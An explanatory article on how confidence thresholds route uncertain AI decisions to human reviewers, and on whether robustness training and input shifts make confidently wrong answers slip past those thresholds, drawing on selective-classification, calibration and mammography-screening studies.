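# Does robustness training weaken the confidence scores used to escalate cases to humans?

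## How does a confidence threshold send hard cases to a human?

Many organisations let an AI system decide routine cases alone and send the rest to people. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen what remains. The sorting usually depends on the model's confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that it attaches to its own answer. When the confidence falls below a set threshold, the system hands the case to a person, which is called escalation.

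Escalation works only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. A wrong answer with high confidence clears the threshold, so no human reviews it. Robustness training, which teaches models to withstand altered inputs such as deliberate attacks or blurred photographs, changes the confidence scores as well as the answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the new scores make escalation better or worse.

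### From raw scores to a threshold

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed list. For each input its last layer produces one raw score per label, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's answer is the label with the largest $p_k$, and most systems use that value as the confidence. Suppose a moderation model scores a post 4 for "allowed", 1 for "spam" and 0 for "hate speech". Softmax gives "allowed" a value of 0.94. For another post with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the answer is still "allowed", but its value is only 0.57. With a threshold of 0.9, the first post stays up without human review and the second goes to a moderator.

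The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that answers given a confidence of 0.94 are right 94 times in 100, even though its values look like probabilities. Doubling all the raw scores of the second post leaves the answer the same but raises the confidence from 0.57 to 0.72. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) accept this in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, since for their purpose the score only has to rank cases sensibly, with right answers above wrong ones.

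Their paper also supplies the standard definitions. Write $\kappa(x)$ for the confidence on input $x$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. The selection rule $g$ is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{answer}) & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 \ (\text{escalate}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, $\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)]$. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

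$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y$ the correct one, and $\ell$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Answering only above a threshold, and abstaining otherwise, is selective prediction. An accepted error is a wrong answer that clears the threshold, and accepted errors make up a share $R \cdot \phi$ of all cases.

Developers choose $\tau$ using held-out data, which are labelled cases the model did not see in training. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Developers can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the selective risk. A platform with a fixed number of moderators would naturally start by setting the coverage, while a hospital would start by capping the risk.

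Geifman and El-Yaniv choose a target error rate first, then look for a threshold that meets it. Their algorithm sorts the held-out cases by confidence and runs a binary search over possible thresholds. At each one, it counts the errors among the accepted cases and computes an upper bound on the true selective risk that holds with a probability the user picks in advance. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a network that classified about 93.5% of images correctly. They set a maximum error rate of 1%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability. The model then answered 78.6% of roughly 5,000 new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

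Out of 1,000 images, the network gets about 65 wrong. The rule accepts about 7 of these errors and sends the other 58 to a person, along with about 156 images that the network classified correctly. Reviewing those extra images seems a fair trade-off. However, the guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. If the images are blurred or someone has tampered with them, the threshold stays the same but the guarantee no longer holds.

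### One mammogram through the rule

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated the escalation rule on past exams from the German national breast screening programme, using a model from the Berlin company Vara.

In the simulation, the model scores how suspicious a mammogram looks, and two cut-offs determine what happens next. A score below the lower cut-off counts as "confidently normal", and the simulation closes the case without a radiologist reading the exam. A score between the two counts as uncertain, so a radiologist reads the exam without seeing the model's output. A score above the upper cut-off counts as "confidently suspicious", and if the radiologist finds nothing, a warning prompts a second look. The simulation assumed that the radiologist always accepts the warning. With only two possible labels,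 this is the same threshold rule as before, except that "normal" and "suspicious" each have their own threshold. The researchers tuned both thresholds on validation data because a missed cancer and a false alarm do different kinds of harm.

The model was less accurate than the average radiologist when it read every exam. With escalation, the model and radiologist together found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. The model correctly closed 63.0% of exams at screening sites it had never seen. So a model that is less accurate overall can still be worth using on the cases where its confidence is high, provided those are cases it tends to read correctly.

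An accepted error here is an exam that scores below the lower cut-off even though the woman has a tumour. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how a later version of the system performed in real screening of 461,818 women. The software tagged 262,055 exams as normal, but radiologists still read all of them and found 45 cancers. Had the software closed those cases alone, each of the 45 would have been an accepted error. That is about 1.7 per 10,000 tagged exams, compared with 62 cancers per 10,000 women screened overall. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the count excludes cancers that the radiologists also missed.

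The software may now close such cases in practice. In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for a mode in which the AI reports clearly normal screening exams without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads every other exam, according to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. A monitoring system sets the operating point separately for each screening site and tracks changes in the mammography hardware, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This precaution makes sense if a new machine can shift the scores while the cut-offs stay the same.

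### Where the rule comes from

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces the threshold rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on what researchers now call the reject option. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection some fixed amount $c$. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $1-p$ for answering and $c$ for rejecting. The model minimizes the expected penalty by answering whenever $p \ge 1-c$. If the penalty for a human review is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.9.

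Chow's argument uses the true probability $p$, but a neural network only estimates it. If answers at 0.9 confidence are right 70% of the time, the rule accepts each one at an expected cost of 0.3, when a review would cost 0.1.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep networks using risk and coverage instead of costs, because in many applications, such as an autopilot that disengages, nobody can set sensible costs. They also compared softmax confidence with a score computed by running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varies. Softmax confidence did better on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where its error rate at 60% coverage was 10%, compared with more than 20% for the other score.

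A fixed threshold treats the human as equally reliable on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop that assumption in a method they call learning to defer. They imagine a model that is poor at detecting one unusual, unpigmented form of melanoma. The reject option would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting this form, the model should answer despite its doubts. Their training objective therefore replaces the fixed cost of rejection with the human's own expected loss on the case. Mozannar and Sontag derive the ideal rule for this setting, which is to defer when

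$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \le P(\text{human is right} \mid x).$$

If the human is equally reliable on every case, the right-hand side is constant and the rule reduces to a single threshold. Unlike a plain threshold, learning to defer requires records of human decisions. It does not automatically protect against overconfidence, because the left-hand side is still the model's chance of being right, and overestimating that chance keeps a case from the human just as it does under Chow's rule.

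### Three kinds of robustness training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. A person comparing the two versions of a photograph may see no difference. Researchers define "slightly" by setting a size limit $\varepsilon$ and allowing only altered inputs $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original input and $p$ determines how the change is measured. With $p=\infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, and a common choice for small colour images is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With $p=2$, the limit applies to the overall size of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others hardly change.

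Adversarial training builds such attacks into the learning process. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\right].$$

For each training image, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed alteration can cause. Searching every alteration is infeasible, so the usual method, projected gradient descent, approximates the worst one. It starts from a random point within the limit, takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, under its original label. The next round attacks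 the updated model, so the alterations keep changing as the model improves. Some variants also use the unaltered image in training. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) explains that one of these, TRADES, balances accuracy on clean images against a penalty for predictions that differ between the clean and altered versions. Researchers judge the outcome by clean accuracy, on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, on inputs altered by an attack.

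Data augmentation also trains on altered copies, but it chooses the alterations without using the model. A program flips, crops or blurs each image at random, and training lowers the average loss over these changes, whereas adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss. The changes can be far larger than any usual $\varepsilon$, since a mirror image may differ from the original in nearly every pixel. The aim is often to improve corruption accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs with ordinary damage. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, cite earlier work in which training with artificial blur helped on photographs that were already blurry. They also caution that robustness to synthetic changes need not carry over to the changes that occur in use.

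To collect adversarial data, annotators write or find new inputs that the current model gets wrong, label them correctly and add them to the training set. For a moderation filter, they might write insults that it lets through. These inputs are not altered copies of old ones, so no $\varepsilon$ limits them.

The three methods affect a model differently, so a finding about confidence under one may not hold for the others.

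### The errors that remain

Robustness training can remove errors and still make escalation worse. The invented figures below compare results on 1,000 attacked images before and after this training, using the same threshold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong answers escalated | 300 | 40 |
| Accepted errors | 100 | 160 |
| Right answers accepted | 500 | 640 |
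| Coverage | 60% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 16.7% | 20% |

Robust accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, which looks like an improvement to a developer who tracks only accuracy. But 60 more errors now get past the threshold, and the human reviewer receives half as many cases. Sournac and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which confident mistakes under attack get past the rejection rule. They point out that adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss without explicitly requiring the remaining errors to rank as more uncertain.

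The threshold could just as well catch a larger share of errors than before, if the errors that remain after retraining are the hardest cases and confidence falls with difficulty. An operator can also choose a new threshold after retraining, but this helps only if wrong answers still tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones.

Let $e$ be the model's error rate and $h$ the share of its errors whose confidence reaches the threshold. Accepted errors then make up a fraction $e \cdot h$ of all cases. In the example, this fraction is $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.10$ before robustness training and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ after. Robustness training aims to lower $e$, but it may also raise $h$ if the remaining errors tend to have high confidence. If $h$ rises by a larger factor than $e$ falls, the fraction of accepted errors grows.

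## Which faults in a model's confidence keep errors from reaching a human?

Three faults can let a wrong answer clear the threshold. The model may be badly calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right much less than 90% of the time, so an operator who trusts the number sets the threshold too low. The model may rank its answers badly, giving wrong ones as much confidence as right ones, so no threshold separates them. Or the scores may have changed since the operator chose the threshold. Operators can often easily correct poor calibration with a formula, and a misplaced threshold with fresh labelled data. Bad ranking is harder to repair, and the most common measure of calibration doesn't detect it.

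### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P\big(f(x) = y \mid \kappa(x) = p\big) = p.$$

Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into $M$ bins of similar confidence, often 15 of equal width, and compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

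$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the number of answers in total. If 300 of 1,000 answers have a confidence near 0.9 and 240 of those are right, the gap in that bin is 0.1 and it adds 0.03 to the ECE.

Better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but also overconfident by a wide margin. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on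 those images rose.

ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so models with opposite faults can have the same value. It also pools cases that an operator may need to assess separately. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, and the pooled value of 0.37 was far from both.

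### Ranking

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for escalation. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is zero, but a threshold of 0.90 accepts every error and a threshold of 0.96 sends every case to a human. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) contrasts this model with one that is right 40% of the time and gives its right answers a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4. The second model has a high ECE of 0.4, yet a threshold of 0.5 sends all of its wrong answers to a human and none of its right ones.

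AUROC for error detection measures this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but it has a simpler meaning. Draw one right answer $x_r$ and one wrong answer $x_w$ at random. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\kappa(x_r) > \kappa(x_w)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\kappa(x_r) = \kappa(x_w)\big).$$

The model with constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the 40% model has a perfect 1. Galil and colleagues measured 523 image classifiers on ImageNet and found AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.88.

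In real moderation models too, better calibration doesn't always mean that confidence is better at separating errors from correct answers. In Hu's main ranking of five language models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127, compared with 0.168 for Gemma-2-9B. Hu then simulated sending the less confident half of the items to a human. Gemma's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all items. OLMo's was still 24.7%, down from about 32%. Part of the difference is due to Gemma being more accurate to begin with, but its error rate also fell by about half, while OLMo's fell by only about a quarter. Choosing the model with the lowest ECE would therefore have been a mistake for escalation.

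### What rescaling can and can't repair

Suppose an operator replaces each confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with $\phi(\kappa(x))$, where $\phi$ is any strictly increasing function. Then

$$\kappa(x) \ge \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \phi(\kappa(x)) \ge \phi(\tau).$$

Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores may greatly improve the ECE, but it can't change the AUROC. If the threshold moves along with the scores, the model accepts exactly the same cases as before. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such recalibration doesn't change selective accuracy at any coverage. They also advise against methods that replace a whole range of scores with a single value, because these erase the order within the range.

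The most popular recalibration method is temperature scaling. It divides all the raw scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the $T$ that minimizes the usual training loss on held-out cases. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a single value of $T$ is best as long as the model gets at least one held-out case wrong. If it gets them all right, perhaps because there are too few, the fit keeps lowering $T$ and pushes the confidence towards 1. Temperature scaling never changes the model's answer, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps the largest score largest.

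In Hu's study, all six general-purpose models were overconfident, and the best temperatures for correcting them ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Fitting a temperature to each model cut expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the error rates after human review.

Hu's task had only two labels, "flag" and "do not flag", and that guarantees the result. With more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. To see why, write $d_j$ for the gap between the top raw score and the score of rival label $j$. The confidence is then

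$$\kappa_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}.$$

With two labels there is only one gap, so the case with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three labels the sum has two terms, and temperature changes their relative weight. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, case A has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, so its gaps are 1 and 1. Case B has scores of 0, −0.1 and −3, so its gaps are 0.1 and 3. At $T=1$ A has the higher confidence, 0.576 to 0.512, but at $T=3$ B does, 0.428 to 0.411. At a low temperature the smallest gap matters most, while at a very high one only the sum of the gaps matters, and B has the larger sum. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) also points out that temperature can change the order of inputs by confidence but not the order of labels within one input.

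How much this matters in practice is unclear. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps require finely tuned scores, and on CIFAR-100 they found that temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly helped selective prediction. Galil and colleagues report large, consistent AUROC gains on ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave more room for reordering, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the gains were mostly in models with a fitted temperature below 1. Overconfident models, which have a temperature above 1, tended to lose AUROC. Temperature scaling is therefore a poor way to find more of an overconfident model's errors, even though it improves calibration.

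To rank cases better, a score must carry new information about each case. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved selective accuracy the most, because it changed the order of the cases.

### When the threshold no longer fits

Recalibration can itself break an escalation system. In the moderation example, softmax gave the two posts confidences of 0.94 and 0.57, and the threshold was 0.9, so only the second went to a moderator. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidences to 0.74 and 0.47. Their order stays the same, but both posts now go to a moderator unless someone lowers the threshold.

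*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) contains an extreme case of overconfidence. A model answered medical exam questions and stated its confidence, always between 0.5 and 1. The best temperature for rescaling these values was about 47.9, which compressed them all into the range from 0.50 to 0.62. An operator who kept an old threshold of 0.80 would then escalate every question. With a suitable new threshold, the model would answer and escalate the same questions as before the rescaling.

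Retraining a model or a change in its inputs can raise or lower its confidence scores. If the scores rise and the threshold stays the same, fewer errors reach a human, even if the scores still rank cases as well as before. Resetting the threshold corrects this only approximately, because the new threshold depends on which held-out cases are sampled. Rabanser and Papernot put the resulting error in coverage at roughly $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$, for a target coverage $c$ and $m$ held-out cases. For a target of 82%, that is about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 cases and almost 4 points with 100.

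Calibration matters much less when the threshold is set from observed errors, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's search, than when it is set by treating the score as a probability, as in Chow's rule.

### Measures that cover every threshold

Researchers who compare models often don't know which threshold an operator will use, so they consider every threshold. They sort the $n$ cases from most to least confident and count the wrong answers, $E_i$, among the first $i$. Accepting those $i$ cases gives a coverage of $i/n$ and a selective risk of $E_i/i$. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

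The area under this curve, AURC, is the plain average of the selective risks, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out. AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, averages accepted errors as a share of all cases instead:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_i}{i}, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{E_i}{n}.$$

Lower is better for both. They differ only in the denominator, which strongly affects how much each error counts. An error near the top of the order enters AURC when $i$ is still small, so it makes up a large fraction of the accepted cases. With 1,000 cases, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

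Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced AUGRC for this reason in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They compared two confidence methods on CIFAR-10. One had higher accuracy and better ranking, but it scored worse on AURC because a few of its 446 errors were very confident. Many of the photographs behind such errors turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

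AUGRC also splits neatly into accuracy and ranking. With $a$ for accuracy,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The second term remains even when the ranking is perfect, because a model that answers every case still gives all its wrong answers. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers AUGRC.

AURC mixes accuracy and ranking in a less transparent way. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) tries to isolate ranking by subtracting the AURC of the best possible order, which places every wrong answer below every right one. Galil and colleagues show that the result, called excess AURC, still depends on accuracy. A model that gives every case the same confidence has no ranking ability, yet its excess AURC is 0.318 if it is right 20% of the time and 0.178 if it is right 80% of the time.

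### Confidently wrong on what remains

These measures can give conflicting results on whether training has made escalation worse. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 80 have a confidence of 0.60 and 20 have 0.95. Of the 900 right answers, 100 have 0.60 and 800 have 0.95. Cases with confidence below 0.80 go to a human, who reviews 180 cases and catches 80% of the errors.

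Robustness training now corrects 60 of the low-confidence errors, raises the confidence of those corrected answers to 0.95, and changes nothing else. Of the 40 errors left, half are at 0.95. The average confidence of a wrong answer has risen from 0.67 to 0.775, and only 50% of the errors reach a human. The training added no high-confidence errors, but someone who looked only at these figures would say that it had made the model confidently wrong.

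But the 20 errors that get past the threshold are the same 20 as before. The model answers 880 cases instead of 820, so selective risk falls slightly, from 2.4% to 2.3%, and the human has 60 fewer cases to review. The remaining errors have higher confidence overall only because the training removed the low-confidence ones. In the earlier formula $e \cdot h$, the error rate $e$ fell from 10% to 4%, while the share of errors above the threshold, $h$, rose from 20% to 50%. Both changed by a factor of 2.5, so their product stayed at 2%.

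In a harmful version, the training makes the same 60 corrections but also raises the model's confidence to 0.95 on 15 of the 20 remaining low-confidence errors. Accuracy is 96% in both versions. When a fixed number of reviews covers only some of the cases with equal confidence, the table's figures are based on choosing among those cases at random.

| | Before | Harmless version | Harmful version |
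|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean confidence of wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.775 | 0.91 |
| Share of errors escalated | 80% | 50% | 12.5% |
| ECE | 2.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| AUROC | 84.4% | 69.8% | 51.0% |
| AURC | 3.2% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| AUGRC | 1.90% | 1.24% | 1.96% |
| Accepted errors, threshold 0.80 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Selective risk, threshold 0.80 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Accepted errors with 180 reviews | 20 | 19 | 32 |
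| Accepted errors with 120 reviews | 47 | 20 | 34 |

ECE can't be used to distinguish the harmful version from the harmless one. It gets worse in the harmless version because the model has become underconfident. Answers with a confidence of 0.60 used to be right 56% of the time and are now right 83% of the time. ECE is even slightly lower in the harmful version than in the harmless one.

AUROC falls in both versions. It compares the model's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in the remaining errors, so it drops when training removes the errors that were easiest to spot. Ding and colleagues made the reverse point in 2019. If a model's least confident right answers become wrong and the scores stay the same, AUROC can rise even though the model has only got worse. Galil and colleagues reply that a changed answer would normally come with a changed score, and that accuracy and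 AUROC were almost uncorrelated across their 523 models. That is good evidence that AUROC doesn't generally favour inaccurate models, but we can infer little from it about one model before and after training, because training may well remove the low-confidence errors first.

A fair test of harm fixes the number of cases humans review, and therefore the coverage, then counts the accepted errors. With 180 reviews, 20 errors get through before training, compared with 19 in the harmless version and 32 in the harmful one. Researchers can also fix the selective risk and compare coverage. Sournac and colleagues do this at a risk of 5%, but their main measure is AUGRC.

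The answer can depend on how many cases the human can review. If the limit is 120, even the harmful version is an improvement, with 34 accepted errors instead of 47, because the system would have to accept 60 of the original model's doubtful answers. AUGRC averages over all workloads, so it barely reflects the harm. Real models show similar reversals. Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate on ImageNet overall than a smaller model, ViT-B/32-SAM, and had the better AURC. Yet the smaller model was more than 95% accurate at any coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL never reached 95%, so the smaller model is the better choice for an operator who needs that accuracy.

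## How reliable is confidence when the inputs change?

Distribution shift occurs when a model's inputs differ from its training data, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a platform's users start posting about a new topic. Under shift, ordinary models, those without robustness training, become less accurate, and their confidence usually doesn't fall enough to match. They are the baseline for judging robustness training. A robustly trained model that is confidently wrong on blurred images is a worse choice for escalation only if an ordinary model would have done better on the same images.

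### Damaged photographs in 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, took networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and tested them on damaged copies. They used 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five intensities each, which gave 80 damaged test sets per dataset. They compared seven ways to obtain a confidence score. The first is plain softmax confidence, and the second adds temperature scaling fitted on undamaged images. The third, an ensemble, averages the outputs of ten networks that started training from different random settings. The other four add randomness inside one network and average over many runs.

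Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as damage to the test data increased. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for three of the methods. The median describes a typical damaged test set, and a quarter of the sets had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
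| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still removed more than half of the calibration error on a typical damaged CIFAR-10 set. But on a quarter of the sets the remaining error was above 0.18, although the same temperature gave good calibration on undamaged images. A single temperature corrects the overconfidence that a model has on the old data, but heavy damage adds more. Temperature scaling even made calibration worse on a dataset of online adverts, where the researchers replaced more and more entries with random ones. It raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

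Ensembles did best on both photograph collections. A likely reason is that separately trained networks make similar predictions on familiar images and different predictions on strange ones, so averaging their outputs lowers confidence where it should be low. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because a single network with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy damage. Five networks gave most of the benefit. On the adverts, however, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, about the same as for plain softmax.

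Sometimes none of the model's labels is correct, and only a human can give the right answer. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then added sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right. In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) built a similar test from ImageNet, with 266 classes for training and 266 that the model never saw. They set the threshold to reject 5% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones got past it. Ensembles were again among the best methods, and temperature scaling made little difference.

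### Compared with a perfect ranking

Calibration error leaves out ranking, which Rabanser measures by comparing a model with an ideal version of itself that has the same accuracy but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the accuracy is $a$, the ideal version's accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

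A model that is right 80% of the time could at best answer 80% of cases without an error, and every answer beyond that would be wrong. The gap at coverage $c$ is the difference between the best possible accuracy at that coverage and the model's accuracy on the cases it accepts. The area between the two curves is the total gap over all coverages, which equals the excess AURC from the previous section.

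Rabanser tested a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10-C, a set of damaged CIFAR-10 photographs. The area was 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 on the most severely damaged ones. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides that the model checks for cancer, the area was already 0.081 on slides from hospitals that had supplied training data, and the curve fell further below the ideal on slides from a new hospital.

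From this Rabanser concludes that abstaining no longer singles out the easy cases. That seems too strong for the damaged photographs, because excess AURC also depends on accuracy, as Galil and colleagues showed. If confidence carried no information, the model would have accuracy $a$ at every coverage, and the area would be

$$\int_0^1 \big(\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) - a\big)\,dc = -a \ln a.$$

A random order would have given an area larger than 0.106 unless accuracy was still above about 88% at the highest severity, which is unlikely. So confidence still sorted the damaged images better than chance, but less well than it sorted the clean ones.

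### An old threshold on new data

A change in the inputs can alter both how many cases clear the confidence threshold and what share of them the model gets wrong. In a hypothetical example, a hospital chooses a threshold that sends 200 of 1,000 held-out scans to doctors, and the model gets 2% of the other 800 wrong. If a new scanner then produces slightly blurred images, the number of scans that clear the threshold may change, and so may the 2% error rate.

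| | Held-out scans | New scanner, same threshold | New scanner, lower threshold | New scanner, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the model answers | 800 | 650 | 800 | 250 |
| Accepted errors | 16 | 65 | 110 | 5 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 10% | 13.75% | 2% |
| Scans sent to doctors | 200 | 350 | 200 | 750 |

With the old threshold, the doctors have 75% more scans to read, and the error rate among the model's answers is five times what the hospital planned for. No change to the threshold can restore both original figures. Lowering it enough to restore the workload lets through even more errors, while raising it enough to restore the planned error rate leaves the doctors reading three quarters of all scans.

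In this example the model's confidence at least falls, so the doctors notice that something has changed. If confidence had stayed high despite the blur, they would have received the usual 200 scans or fewer, and the errors would have gone unnoticed.

Koh and colleagues point out that even a model that isn't robust might stay accurate on the new cases that most resemble its training data and abstain on the others. They cite several studies in which abstaining improved accuracy when the inputs changed. But they also cite work in which it was hard to keep the share of escalated cases steady, and in which confidence scores drifted over time.

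*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the trade-off on requests to a virtual assistant. Requests that fitted none of the tasks the assistant could handle made up 6.25% of the original data. When their share rose to 30%, the precision of the old rule fell to 75.3%. The researchers then reweighted the old data to match the new mix exactly and chose a new threshold. Precision recovered to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests.

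That repair works only if the operator knows how the mix has changed. If the requests look the same but the right answers to some of them are now different, reweighting doesn't help. For a 5% shift of this kind, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3% at about half the coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated rule escalated everything. Monitoring was also unreliable, since 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

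Formal guarantees like Geifman and El-Yaniv's can also fail under shift. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), a controlled shift led to violations of one type of certified risk limit in 11 to 30% of runs. The researchers then calculated a separate threshold for each group of data and applied the strictest one to every case, which cut violations to between 0 and 7%. But with the error rate limited to 10%, the share of cases the model could answer fell from 62% to 2%, because the hardest group set the threshold for all of them.

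### When the errors fall on one group

A confidence threshold that works well on average can fail badly for a particular group, even when the inputs haven't changed. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. One task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

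On all five collections, average accuracy rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing. In a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model went from answering every case to answering half. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. On the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. In the hair-colour task, where gender was the misleading clue, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because the model's more confident answers in that group were more likely to be wrong.

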